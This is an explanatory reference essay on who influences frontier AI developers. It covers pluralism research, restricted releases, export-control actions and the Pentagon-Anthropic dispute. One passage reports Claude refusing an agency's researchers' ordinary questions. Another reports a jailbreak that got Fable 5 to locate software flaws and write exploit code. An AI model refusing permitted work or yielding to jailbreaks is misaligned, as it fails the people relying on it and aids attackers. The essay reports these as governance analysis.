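# Who can influence frontier AI developers: access, pluralism and elite influence in AI governance

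## What does it mean to influence an AI developer, and when is that influence pluralist?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. There are few others because most companies, universities and governments cannot obtain the money and computing power needed to train such a model. Businesses, public agencies and ordinary people use these models, so a small number of executives and researchers make decisions that affect many people who have no formal say in them.

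AI governance means attempts to steer those decisions, from inside or outside the companies. Outside influence became a more pressing issue in 2026, when developers repeatedly gave only selected users access to their most capable models, a practice called restricted release. Developers usually do this because they fear misuse. The usual worry is that they will then listen only to those users. Whether that worry is justified depends on what influence is and how to tell who has it, and political scientists were debating both questions long before AI companies existed.

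### Decisions, influence and access

Outsiders may want to influence several different decisions. A developer chooses how large a model to train, on which data and for which abilities. It chooses when to release the model, and to whom. It also chooses the safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or running a filter that blocks them. Finally, it writes the rules of use, which set out what customers may do with a deployed model, meaning one that people outside the company can use, openly or under restriction. Someone who can influence one of these decisions often can't influence another. For example, a large customer may well persuade a developer to rewrite a rule of use but have no say in what the company trains next year.

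To influence a decision is to change it from what it would otherwise have been. This definition is hard to apply because nobody observes what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a ministry asks a developer to hold a model back for a month, and the developer does. If the developer would have spent that month fixing a fault anyway, the ministry had no influence, even if both sides say it did. Observers can also miss real influence. If a developer drops a feature because it expects regulators to object, the regulators have influenced it even if they never contacted it.

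Being consulted is not the same as having influence, because a company can invite comments, read them all and then do what it had planned. For this reason, the AI Pluralism Index proposed in *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) gives AI producers no credit for a feedback channel unless they publish what they did with the feedback. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., 2026), a study of how American states govern their own AI systems, notes that most participatory AI efforts reach only the informing and consulting rungs of Arnstein's ladder, a 1969 scale that ranks forms of participation by how much power they give participants.

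Outsiders can influence an AI developer in several ways. Governments can pass laws, which bind a developer whether or not it agrees. Large buyers, which are often governments too, can attach conditions to their contracts. Investors can supply or withhold capital, and suppliers can do the same with the chips, electricity and data-centre space that training requires. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw can report it to the company, which might want to fix it without being pressured. If the company doesn't want to, the tester can try publicity. Customers and employees can also leave for a rival, though the strength of that threat depends on how good the best available rival is.

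Access comes in three kinds, which arguments about restricted release often conflate. Access to use is permission to use a model for one's own tasks. Access to study is permission to test or inspect a model, for example with its safeguards reduced. Access to decision-makers is the ability to get a hearing from the executives or officials who decide. Each kind can lead to influence, but none is influence in itself. A bank with access to use can threaten to end its contract. A university laboratory with access to study may find a serious flaw but fail to get a hearing from anyone senior. A former minister who can phone the chief executive may have more influence than the bank and the laboratory combined, even without access to use or study the model.

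### Pluralists, elitists and the agenda

Under pluralism, many independent groups can each affect decisions and none dominates across issues. Elite influence comes from wealth, office, expertise or connections rather than from numbers of people. The two can overlap. If several elites compete and each regularly loses, the result is pluralist in a thin sense, although most of the population takes no part.

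The classic case for pluralism is Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut. Dahl examined actual decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations to see who had successfully started or vetoed proposals. The most influential people differed across these areas, and Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city.

E. E. Schattschneider had raised a problem for this view a year earlier, in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). Pluralists tend to treat organised groups as stand-ins for the public, but organising takes money, time and education, so the groups that exist lean towards business and the well-off. Even if many of these groups compete, a poor tenant may find none that wants what she wants.

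In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) noted that sociologists who studied power in American towns kept finding it concentrated, while political scientists kept finding it widely spread, which suggests that the methods affected the findings. They objected that Dahl's method only registers decisions that somebody actually takes, so a count of wins and losses misses a second face of power. People with enough power can use prevailing values, institutions and procedures to confine politics to safe questions, so that a grievance never becomes a proposal that somebody has to vote down.

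The objection applies fairly well to AI companies too. If a developer asks the public how its model should answer questions about politics and then follows the answers, Dahl's method would count that as a win for the public. But if nobody ever raised the question of whether to build a more capable model, the public has won only on a matter the developer was willing to give up.

### Gilens and Page's test, and the replies

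In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to settle part of this argument using a dataset that Gilens had built from American opinion polls between 1981 and 2002. It contained 1,779 questions about whether people favoured a particular change in government policy, after Gilens dropped proposals that the government had partly adopted. His team then checked whether each change took place within four years of the poll.

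The regression set three possible sources of influence against one another:

$$\text{adopted} = a + b_1 \cdot \text{citizens} + b_2 \cdot \text{elites} + b_3 \cdot \text{groups} + e$$

Here "adopted" is 1 if the change happened and 0 if it did not. "Citizens" is the estimated support for the change at the 50th income percentile, and "elites" is support at the 90th. "Groups" is an index of where 43 prominent interest groups stood:

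$$\ln(S_f + 0.5\,W_f + 1) - \ln(S_o + 0.5\,W_o + 1)$$

where $S_f$ and $W_f$ count the groups strongly and somewhat in favour, and $S_o$ and $W_o$ those strongly and somewhat opposed. The logarithm is there because an eleventh ally presumably adds less than a second one. All predictors run from 0 to 1, and each coefficient $b$ estimates what one source adds when the others stay fixed. Gilens and Page ran the regression with each predictor alone, then with all three, then with the interest groups split into business groups and mass-membership groups.

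| Predictor | Alone | All three together | Groups split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| All interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 | – |
| Mass-membership groups | – | – | 0.24 |
| Business groups | – | – | 0.43 |

Gilens and Page found that the opinion of average citizens, on its own, predicts policy quite well. When the model also includes elites and interest groups, the coefficient for average citizens drops to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With elites and interest groups neutral, a proposal had roughly a 30 per cent chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens wanted it. When support among elites rose from one in five to four in five, the chance of adoption rose from about 18 to about 45 per cent. Gilens and Page concluded that elites and organised groups have substantial independent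 influence and that ordinary citizens have little or none.

Their results on interest groups are the most relevant to Schattschneider's argument. The positions of business groups had a slight negative correlation with what average citizens wanted (−0.10), and those of mass-membership groups had a slight positive one (0.12). An individual business group was about as influential as an individual mass-membership group, but business had more influence overall because roughly twice as many business groups took part on a typical issue. The whole model accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, so whether a policy passes depends mostly on factors the model doesn't include.

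The main reply is that the rich and the middle mostly want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien re-examined the same 1,779 questions in *When do the Rich Win?* and found that majorities of both groups were on the same side of 1,594 of them, or 89.6 per cent. Of the 185 questions on which they disagreed, the rich won 98 and the middle won 87, a split of 53 to 47 per cent that could easily be chance. The rich did have an advantage in getting new policy adopted, though it fell well short of domination. The government adopted 37 per cent of the changes that only the rich favoured and 26 per cent of those that only the middle favoured.

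Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, argued similarly that even where the two groups differ, policy ends up about where it would if officials followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, answered that people who get what they want because richer people happened to want it too benefit from the outcome but did not cause it. Gilens seems to be right about what influence means, and his point fits the definition given earlier. But if two groups nearly always agree, it is very hard to show which of them the government was following, so the influence of the affluent is hard to establish too.

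This is the core of the newest critique, Enns's (2026) *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. Support at the 50th and 90th income percentiles correlates at 0.94. Gilens had tried to get around this in earlier work by keeping only proposals on which two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns shows that this step creates Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of a dataset weakens or reverses in the combined data. Among the proposals that the rich liked more than the poor did, more support among the poor goes with a better chance of adoption. The same is true among those that the rich liked less. But the first set combines low support among the poor with a higher average rate of adoption, and the second set has the reverse, so pooling them makes the slope for the poor nearly flat.

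Correcting for the paradox still does not make it possible to separate the influence of the rich from that of the poor. Enns simulated policy that followed only the rich, then policy that followed only the poor, and the corrected method gave almost the same estimates for both groups each time. The 2014 regression instead adjusts for measurement error shared by the two income variables. Enns finds that its results are sensitive to the size of that adjustment, which he thinks is almost certainly too large. He falls back on treating the public as one group. In that model, the coefficient is 3.11 for public opinion and 2.37 for business groups (on a different scale from the table above), and the difference is not statistically significant.

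This dataset doesn't support the claim that ordinary Americans have no influence. Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires...”?*, asked Enns roughly whether that means the rich have no special influence, and suggested that most people had only taken the result to mean that the rich have *more* influence. Enns agreed that influence probably differs a lot between the 90th percentile and the very top, but he disputes that the data can show it. The "elite" in the data is a family earning about $155,000 a year in 2022 dollars, which Enns points out is what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn.

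That gap matters more than the statistics when studying AI companies. The people most likely to influence a frontier developer are large investors, heads of supplier firms and senior officials, and a survey of the 90th percentile does not pick them out. The studies also cover American government policy only up to the early 2000s, and government officials, unlike AI developers, have to face voters. No comparable dataset exists for AI developers' decisions. The distinction between coincidence and influence still applies, since a group's approval of what a developer did does not show that the group influenced it.

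### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

AI companies often describe wider access as democratisation, but *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things that people mean by the word. Democratising use means making AI easy for many people to apply to their own purposes. Democratising development means helping more people take part in designing and building it. Democratising profits means spreading the money, whether through taxes, donations or a company's advance promise to give away part of any enormous windfall. Democratising governance means bringing democratic processes into decisions about how companies and governments develop, share, use and regulate AI. Only the last is about influence in the sense used above.

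Researchers show a similar slippage. *Democratising AI* looked at how companies talk about democratisation, while *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) points to technical work that treats it as a matter of access, with criteria such as affordability. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that effective democratisation requires democratic governance, above all for decisions that affect whole societies.

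Seger and colleagues quote Microsoft's plan to "democratize" AI by putting it into every application that people interact with. Such a plan can spread the use of AI without giving users influence over its developer. If it succeeded completely, every office worker would have an AI assistant in their word processor. But they would not have chosen the model, the safeguards or the release date, and some might have preferred not to have an assistant at all. Microsoft might learn from how they use it, but it would still decide whether to change anything.

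Conversely, a public that governed AI might vote to restrict who can use it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI system for discovering drugs, which mostly pharmaceutical researchers need and which others could use to design chemical weapons. Citizens could reasonably decide to license a few users and require that everyone gets the medicines. Governance would then be democratic and the benefits widely shared even though few people used the system, so having few users doesn't by itself determine whether an arrangement is pluralist.

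Open weights are a harder case because they shift some control away from the developer. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Most people use a closed model through a website or app, while the weights stay on machines the developer controls, so the developer can change the model or cut a user off. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it for a new purpose or strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. There are also intermediate arrangements, such as giving the weights only to approved applicants, but these can fail. Meta did this with its LLaMA language model in 2023, and a week later the weights had leaked onto a public file-sharing network.

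Publishing a model's weights does not guarantee that people can use it, either. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, distinguishes a model that is available from one that is accessible. Llama 3 405B, a later open-weight model from Meta, needs so much computing power that many people who are allowed to run it can't, while people with no technical background can use ChatGPT, which is closed, through a text box. People with the hardware and skill to run an open-weight model can therefore ignore the developer's later decisions about that model, but they gain no say over what the developer trains next or whether it publishes the weights again.

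### A working test

The rest of this reference uses four questions to judge any arrangement for deciding about AI, whether it is a law, a customer list or an advisory board. The questions are this reference's own working test, drawn from the arguments above, and nobody has validated them. They don't assess whether an arrangement is safe or wise, since even a thoroughly pluralist process can produce a bad decision.

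Whether influence is pluralist depends partly on how many independent groups can change the outcome. If five companies on an advisory board all depend on the developer for their main product, they are closer to one independent group than to five. Gilens and Page's finding about business groups suggests that numbers still matter, since much of those groups' advantage came from taking part more often.

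One test of pluralism is whether a developer publishes its criteria for deciding who gets access to a model. If it doesn't, applicants, journalists and regulators can't tell a safety judgement from a commercial favour. Published criteria also give outsiders something to challenge, which partly addresses Bachrach and Baratz's worry about questions that never come up.

Gaikwad and colleagues distinguish visibility, where the authorities know what systems they run and who is responsible, from contestability, where an affected person can learn of a decision, challenge it and see it corrected. North Carolina's framework directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but also says that it creates no enforceable right. An agency can therefore follow the rule fully and still leave the person with nothing to invoke. Similarly, a developer that publishes its criteria but hears no appeals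 would leave the people it excludes with no way to challenge its decisions.

Influence is more pluralist when a group that loses in one forum can try another. In Dahl's New Haven, people who had no influence over redevelopment might still have some over schools. With AI, a group that loses in a legislature could go to court, and a group refused by one developer could go to a rival. This helps only if the second forum is really separate from the first. If every rival applies the same exclusions, or if regulatory capture has already steered public rules towards the industry's interests, the group will probably lose again.

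## Who decides who may use the most capable models?

In early April 2026, an American developer could decide alone who used its best model. By late July, Anthropic had withdrawn two models from all their users because of a government order, and OpenAI had agreed to start a release with a short list of customers. CNBC's sources claimed that officials now approved such lists, which the White House denied. Very little had been published about how a company could get on one.

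### The companies draw up the first lists

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a trusted-partner programme that named the organisations allowed to use a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Someone who finds such a flaw can repair it or use it to break in, so Anthropic had no plan to release the model generally. It first gave the model to organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could make repairs before attackers had anything comparable.

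The outside launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks, all American. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, which it did not name, and offered up to $100 million in free usage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and participants could also use Mythos Preview through those services.

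In April Anthropic described the kind of organisation it wanted but gave no threshold. It came closer to giving one on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The criterion was therefore how much damage an attack on the partner would do, rather than how badly the partner needed help. Each new partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

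This is a sensible way to ration a scarce and dangerous tool if the aim is to protect as many people as possible, but it favours very large organisations. A hospital with 200,000 patients would fall far short of the figure, even though its security team is probably much weaker than JPMorganChase's. The hospital might still benefit if the firm that supplies its records software is a partner, and many of the June additions were suppliers of this kind. But it would have to wait for the supplier to find and fix any flaws. Anthropic didn't publish its estimates, and the figure held only for "most" partners, so a rejected applicant couldn't tell whether it was too small or had been turned down for another reason.

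The programme left out the general public and nearly all businesses. The first group included few organisations from power, water and healthcare, as Anthropic acknowledged when it added those sectors in June. Anthropic listed safety testers among its priorities for later expansion, so in the spring the programme mainly let participants use the model rather than study it. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate scheme. About 200 organisations were in the programme, although Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. Neither announcement offered an appeal to anyone Anthropic turned down, though in April the company suggested that an independent third-party body might eventually be the best place for such projects.

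OpenAI had a similar consortium, called Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. A July CNBC report, which also appeared on ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), said both developers had decided for themselves which companies and agencies got their most powerful models, often including major business customers. This makes it hard to tell a safety judgement from a commercial favour, since a large customer may both run software that millions of people depend on and pay the developer a lot of money. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, observed in June that developers were setting such standards ad hoc and differently for different groups. Its *Gatekeeping the Frontier* called for shared benchmarks on who gets access, how and when.

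### Executive Order 14409 asks for a preview

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, the same day that Anthropic expanded Glasswing. According to the lobbying firm BGR, Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the final version as scaled back and its voluntary framework as a workable starting point.

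*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to set up the process it outlines. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, decides after consulting other officials, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. If the model counts, the developer may let the government use it for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together.

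This gives the government access first, then trusted partners, then the public. The 30-day limit applies only to the government's turn, and the order doesn't limit how long trusted partners may have a model before the public does.

Participation is voluntary. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that voluntary participation leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part or if the definition of a covered model is narrow. It also notes that the order itself does not define "covered model".

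The threshold for a covered model depends on classified tests, so outsiders can't check how officials apply it. The secrecy is presumably reasonable, because a public list of tests would show adversaries which abilities American officials worry about most. That reason doesn't obviously apply to the choice of partners, for which the order gives only the purpose of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the security of critical infrastructure. An organisation that isn't chosen has no legal claim under the order, because section 5(c) contains the usual clause ruling out enforceable rights.

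Another part of the order could widen access beyond what Glasswing offered. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These organisations would fall furthest short of Anthropic's figure of 100 million people. But the order doesn't define when access to a model would be appropriate, and it relies on existing funds.

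### The Commerce Department forces a withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. In its launch post, Anthropic described Fable 5 as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available.

Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. American rules also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreign national gets controlled technology without anyone sending it abroad, so the order could apply even to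 a foreign engineer working in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

The government had chosen to exclude only foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that night. The company later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases,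 but it said they should do so through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, and that the directive did not follow such a process.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, says the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

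If those tests are right, the government removed a model over an ability that other models on sale still offered. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and officials may have had information they didn't share. Without a published criterion, outsiders can't tell whether the Commerce Department misjudged the danger or applied a stricter standard than Anthropic's.

### The terms on which access returned

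On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that day that it no longer needed a licence to export them, including by deemed export. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5.

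The technical concession was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding, which made the product slightly worse for programmers uninvolved in the dispute.

Anthropic also promised government officials expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with its staff working alongside government testers. It promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside computing power for their research and help write a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic presented this list as a mixture of existing work and new proposals. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s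 return* drew a more direct link, reporting that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments.

Lutnick gave a different description. In a post on X, he wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). "Alignment" could refer only to the new classifier, but it could also cover much that is unrelated to software flaws. Another developer reading the post would struggle to work out how to avoid the same treatment.

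The Commerce Department made this decision alone, and Anthropic got its models back by negotiating with the department. Anthropic's customers, including the foreign nationals whom the directive named, had no part in the talks.

### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request

Before Anthropic's dispute was over, OpenAI announced that its next models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, would go first to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said it had shown the models to the federal government and was limiting the preview "at their request", Combs reported in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*. The company called this a short-term step and expected to release the models more broadly within weeks. It said it did not want restricted releases to become the long-term approach and was working with the administration on a repeatable process for future models.

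OpenAI described its partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government". This wording suggests that OpenAI chose the partners and officials saw their names. It doesn't establish whether officials could reject a partner, or whether OpenAI left out organisations it expected them to dislike. The government's request clearly changed the release, since OpenAI said both that the government had asked and that OpenAI would rather not work this way. The announcement gave no criterion for choosing partners and no way for organisations outside the group to appeal.

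At least 100 AI executives, cybersecurity experts and academics wrote to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to object to the administration's moves. Combs also quoted John Coleman of FIRE, a free-speech organisation, who warned that a few people would control a powerful technology without democratic transparency. The government lifted its controls on Anthropic within days of this coverage. The timing is weak evidence that the letter had influence, because officials had already been negotiating with Anthropic for two weeks and had approved the partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June.

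### Gold Eagle and the disputed list

On 14 July the administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the June order had called for. Such a clearinghouse collects reports of flaws, checks them, decides which are most urgent and gets the repairs to whoever needs them. It also saves several organisations from scanning the same code. The White House (2026) described this work in its announcement and named the departments responsible, chiefly the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Department of War. It did not mention choosing who may use AI models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) advised clients that key questions about the initiative remained open.

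Three days later, CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which companies and other bodies could use the latest frontier models, a decision developers had previously made. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases, that all testing and meetings are voluntary, and that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

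CNBC attributed the main claim to two unnamed people "familiar with the matter". It attributed each of its two most specific claims to only one person: that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving access, and that future roll-outs would need explicit government approval of each partner. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) presented the change as fact the next day, but it relied on CNBC, so it doesn't count as a second source.

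The denial also came from an official CNBC did not name, who referred reporters to the executive order. The order supports the denial on the formal point, since section 3(c) disclaims any power to require clearance. But CNBC's sources were talking about which organisations get a model early, while the official was talking about when and how widely a company releases it. A developer could be free to choose its release date and still need approval for every organisation on its list of early users. The order provides for the government to help select those organisations.

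By July, every developer had recently watched the Commerce Department force a competitor's main product offline in a single evening, without giving detailed reasons. A company in that position might agree to almost any request, and both sides could truthfully call the agreement voluntary. The Congressional Research Service made a milder version of this point, suggesting that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect industry compliance with the order.

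CNBC's sources may have been wrong about the mechanism. The order covers the clearinghouse in section 2(d) and the selection of trusted partners in section 3(b), and it gives the clearinghouse no role in selecting anyone. Gold Eagle could have taken on that role informally, but neither the order nor the White House's announcement shows that it did.

The strongest evidence that officials approved individual users comes from Anthropic, which said publicly that Mythos 5 returned to certain American organisations after the government's approval on 26 June. The export controls were still in force then, so the government had the legal power to withhold approval. CNBC's anonymous sources say the government has approved partner lists for models under no such controls, but the anonymous official denies this. OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.6 establishes only that officials knew the names. It seems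 likely that officials had a real say over early access by July, but it is much less certain that they had a veto over every name.

Companies acted as though there was a list worth joining. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership of the trusted-partner programme possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, and reported that people outside the administration were confused about the programme. Under Glasswing, by contrast, applicants could at least read Anthropic's account of what its partners had in common.

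The list could cover only developers that the American government can reach. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had reportedly helped to defeat the first draft of the executive order, responded that the rest of the world would not follow American rules.

### From September to December

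In August, an official said the administration had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework might have settled who decides access to the most capable models, but the White House still hadn't released it on 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. A developer or an applicant could therefore be subject to a finished procedure that the public couldn't read.

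On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, and members of Project Glasswing were to move into one called Specialized Access. Security teams apply for the tier that suits their work, and each tier includes the company's most capable models, with fewer of the classifiers that block cyber requests. Anthropic still decides who qualifies, but organisations can now put themselves forward, whereas the company drew up its earlier list mostly by approaching others or through channels it did not describe. Those without special access can use the Fable line. A later version, described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, is available to paying subscribers and developers at a lower price than the previous one.

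On 29 September, Trump and technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement and the government's most visible one with the developers that autumn. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explained that it calls for each company to have technical controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. These measures concern whether a developer can control its models, and a company could adopt all of them without telling anyone how it picks its early users.

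Officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to set dates for putting the accord into practice. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House announced no date for publishing criteria for who may use a restricted model, or for allowing appeals against refusals.

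## By what means can governments make a developer change course?

The Commerce Department used existing export controls when it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models in June. Governments can also buy from a developer only on certain terms, or pass a law with penalties. Or they can investigate a company or ask it for a promise, and the company may cooperate because it fears something worse.

### Buying on conditions: the Pentagon and Anthropic

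American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that in July 2025 Anthropic and three other American companies each signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Anthropic's usage rules for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting the AI kill without a person deciding.

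Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these prohibitions and could not see how the department used the model. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard one of the resulting lawsuits, included both points among the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch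 to another supplier.

Hegseth and Anthropic disagreed about who decides whether a lawful use is too dangerous. Hegseth argued that a supplier should never hold a veto over the military, which has some force, since voters can remove a government but not Amodei. Anthropic argued that it knew better than its customer where its product fails. Both can be right, and in most markets two sides with this disagreement would not sign a contract.

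Instead, on 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might get Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. It is hard to justify both threats, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to the military and the second implies that it is essential.

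Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. Within about a week, several agencies had cancelled or blocked Claude, including the State Department, the Treasury, the federal personnel office and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

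According to unrebutted evidence in the California case, the measures would have cost Anthropic 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. Anthropic still kept both prohibitions. The department had got most of what it wanted through ordinary bargaining before it made any threats, and there is no sign that the threats or penalties got it anything more from Anthropic.

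### Two courts disagree

The department based its designation on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which it did on 9 March. The California case concerned a 2010 provision on sabotage of sensitive military systems by an "adversary". Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against the department on 27 August. She found that the department had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the 2010 provision gave Hegseth no power to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

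Lin relied partly on what officials did. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the four-page memo that called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. The morning after Hegseth made the designation final, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Other agencies were soon working with Anthropic on Mythos. But Lin didn't order the department to buy Claude, and she said it remained free to choose its suppliers and end its contracts lawfully.

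The other case, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges split over whether the Act requires malice. The majority thought it was enough that Claude might be unreliable during an operation, whatever Anthropic intended. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law required the same hostile intent as the 2010 law.

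The majority pointed to evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Lin appears to have considered the same incidents and given them little weight. The refusals she described came from the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix them. Amodei had also told the department that he had no objection to the operation.

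The courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failed negotiations. Settling this would require knowing what Hegseth would have done if Anthropic had refused the same terms quietly. The posts by Hegseth and Trump attack both the company's contract terms and its politics, so they give some support to each court's view.

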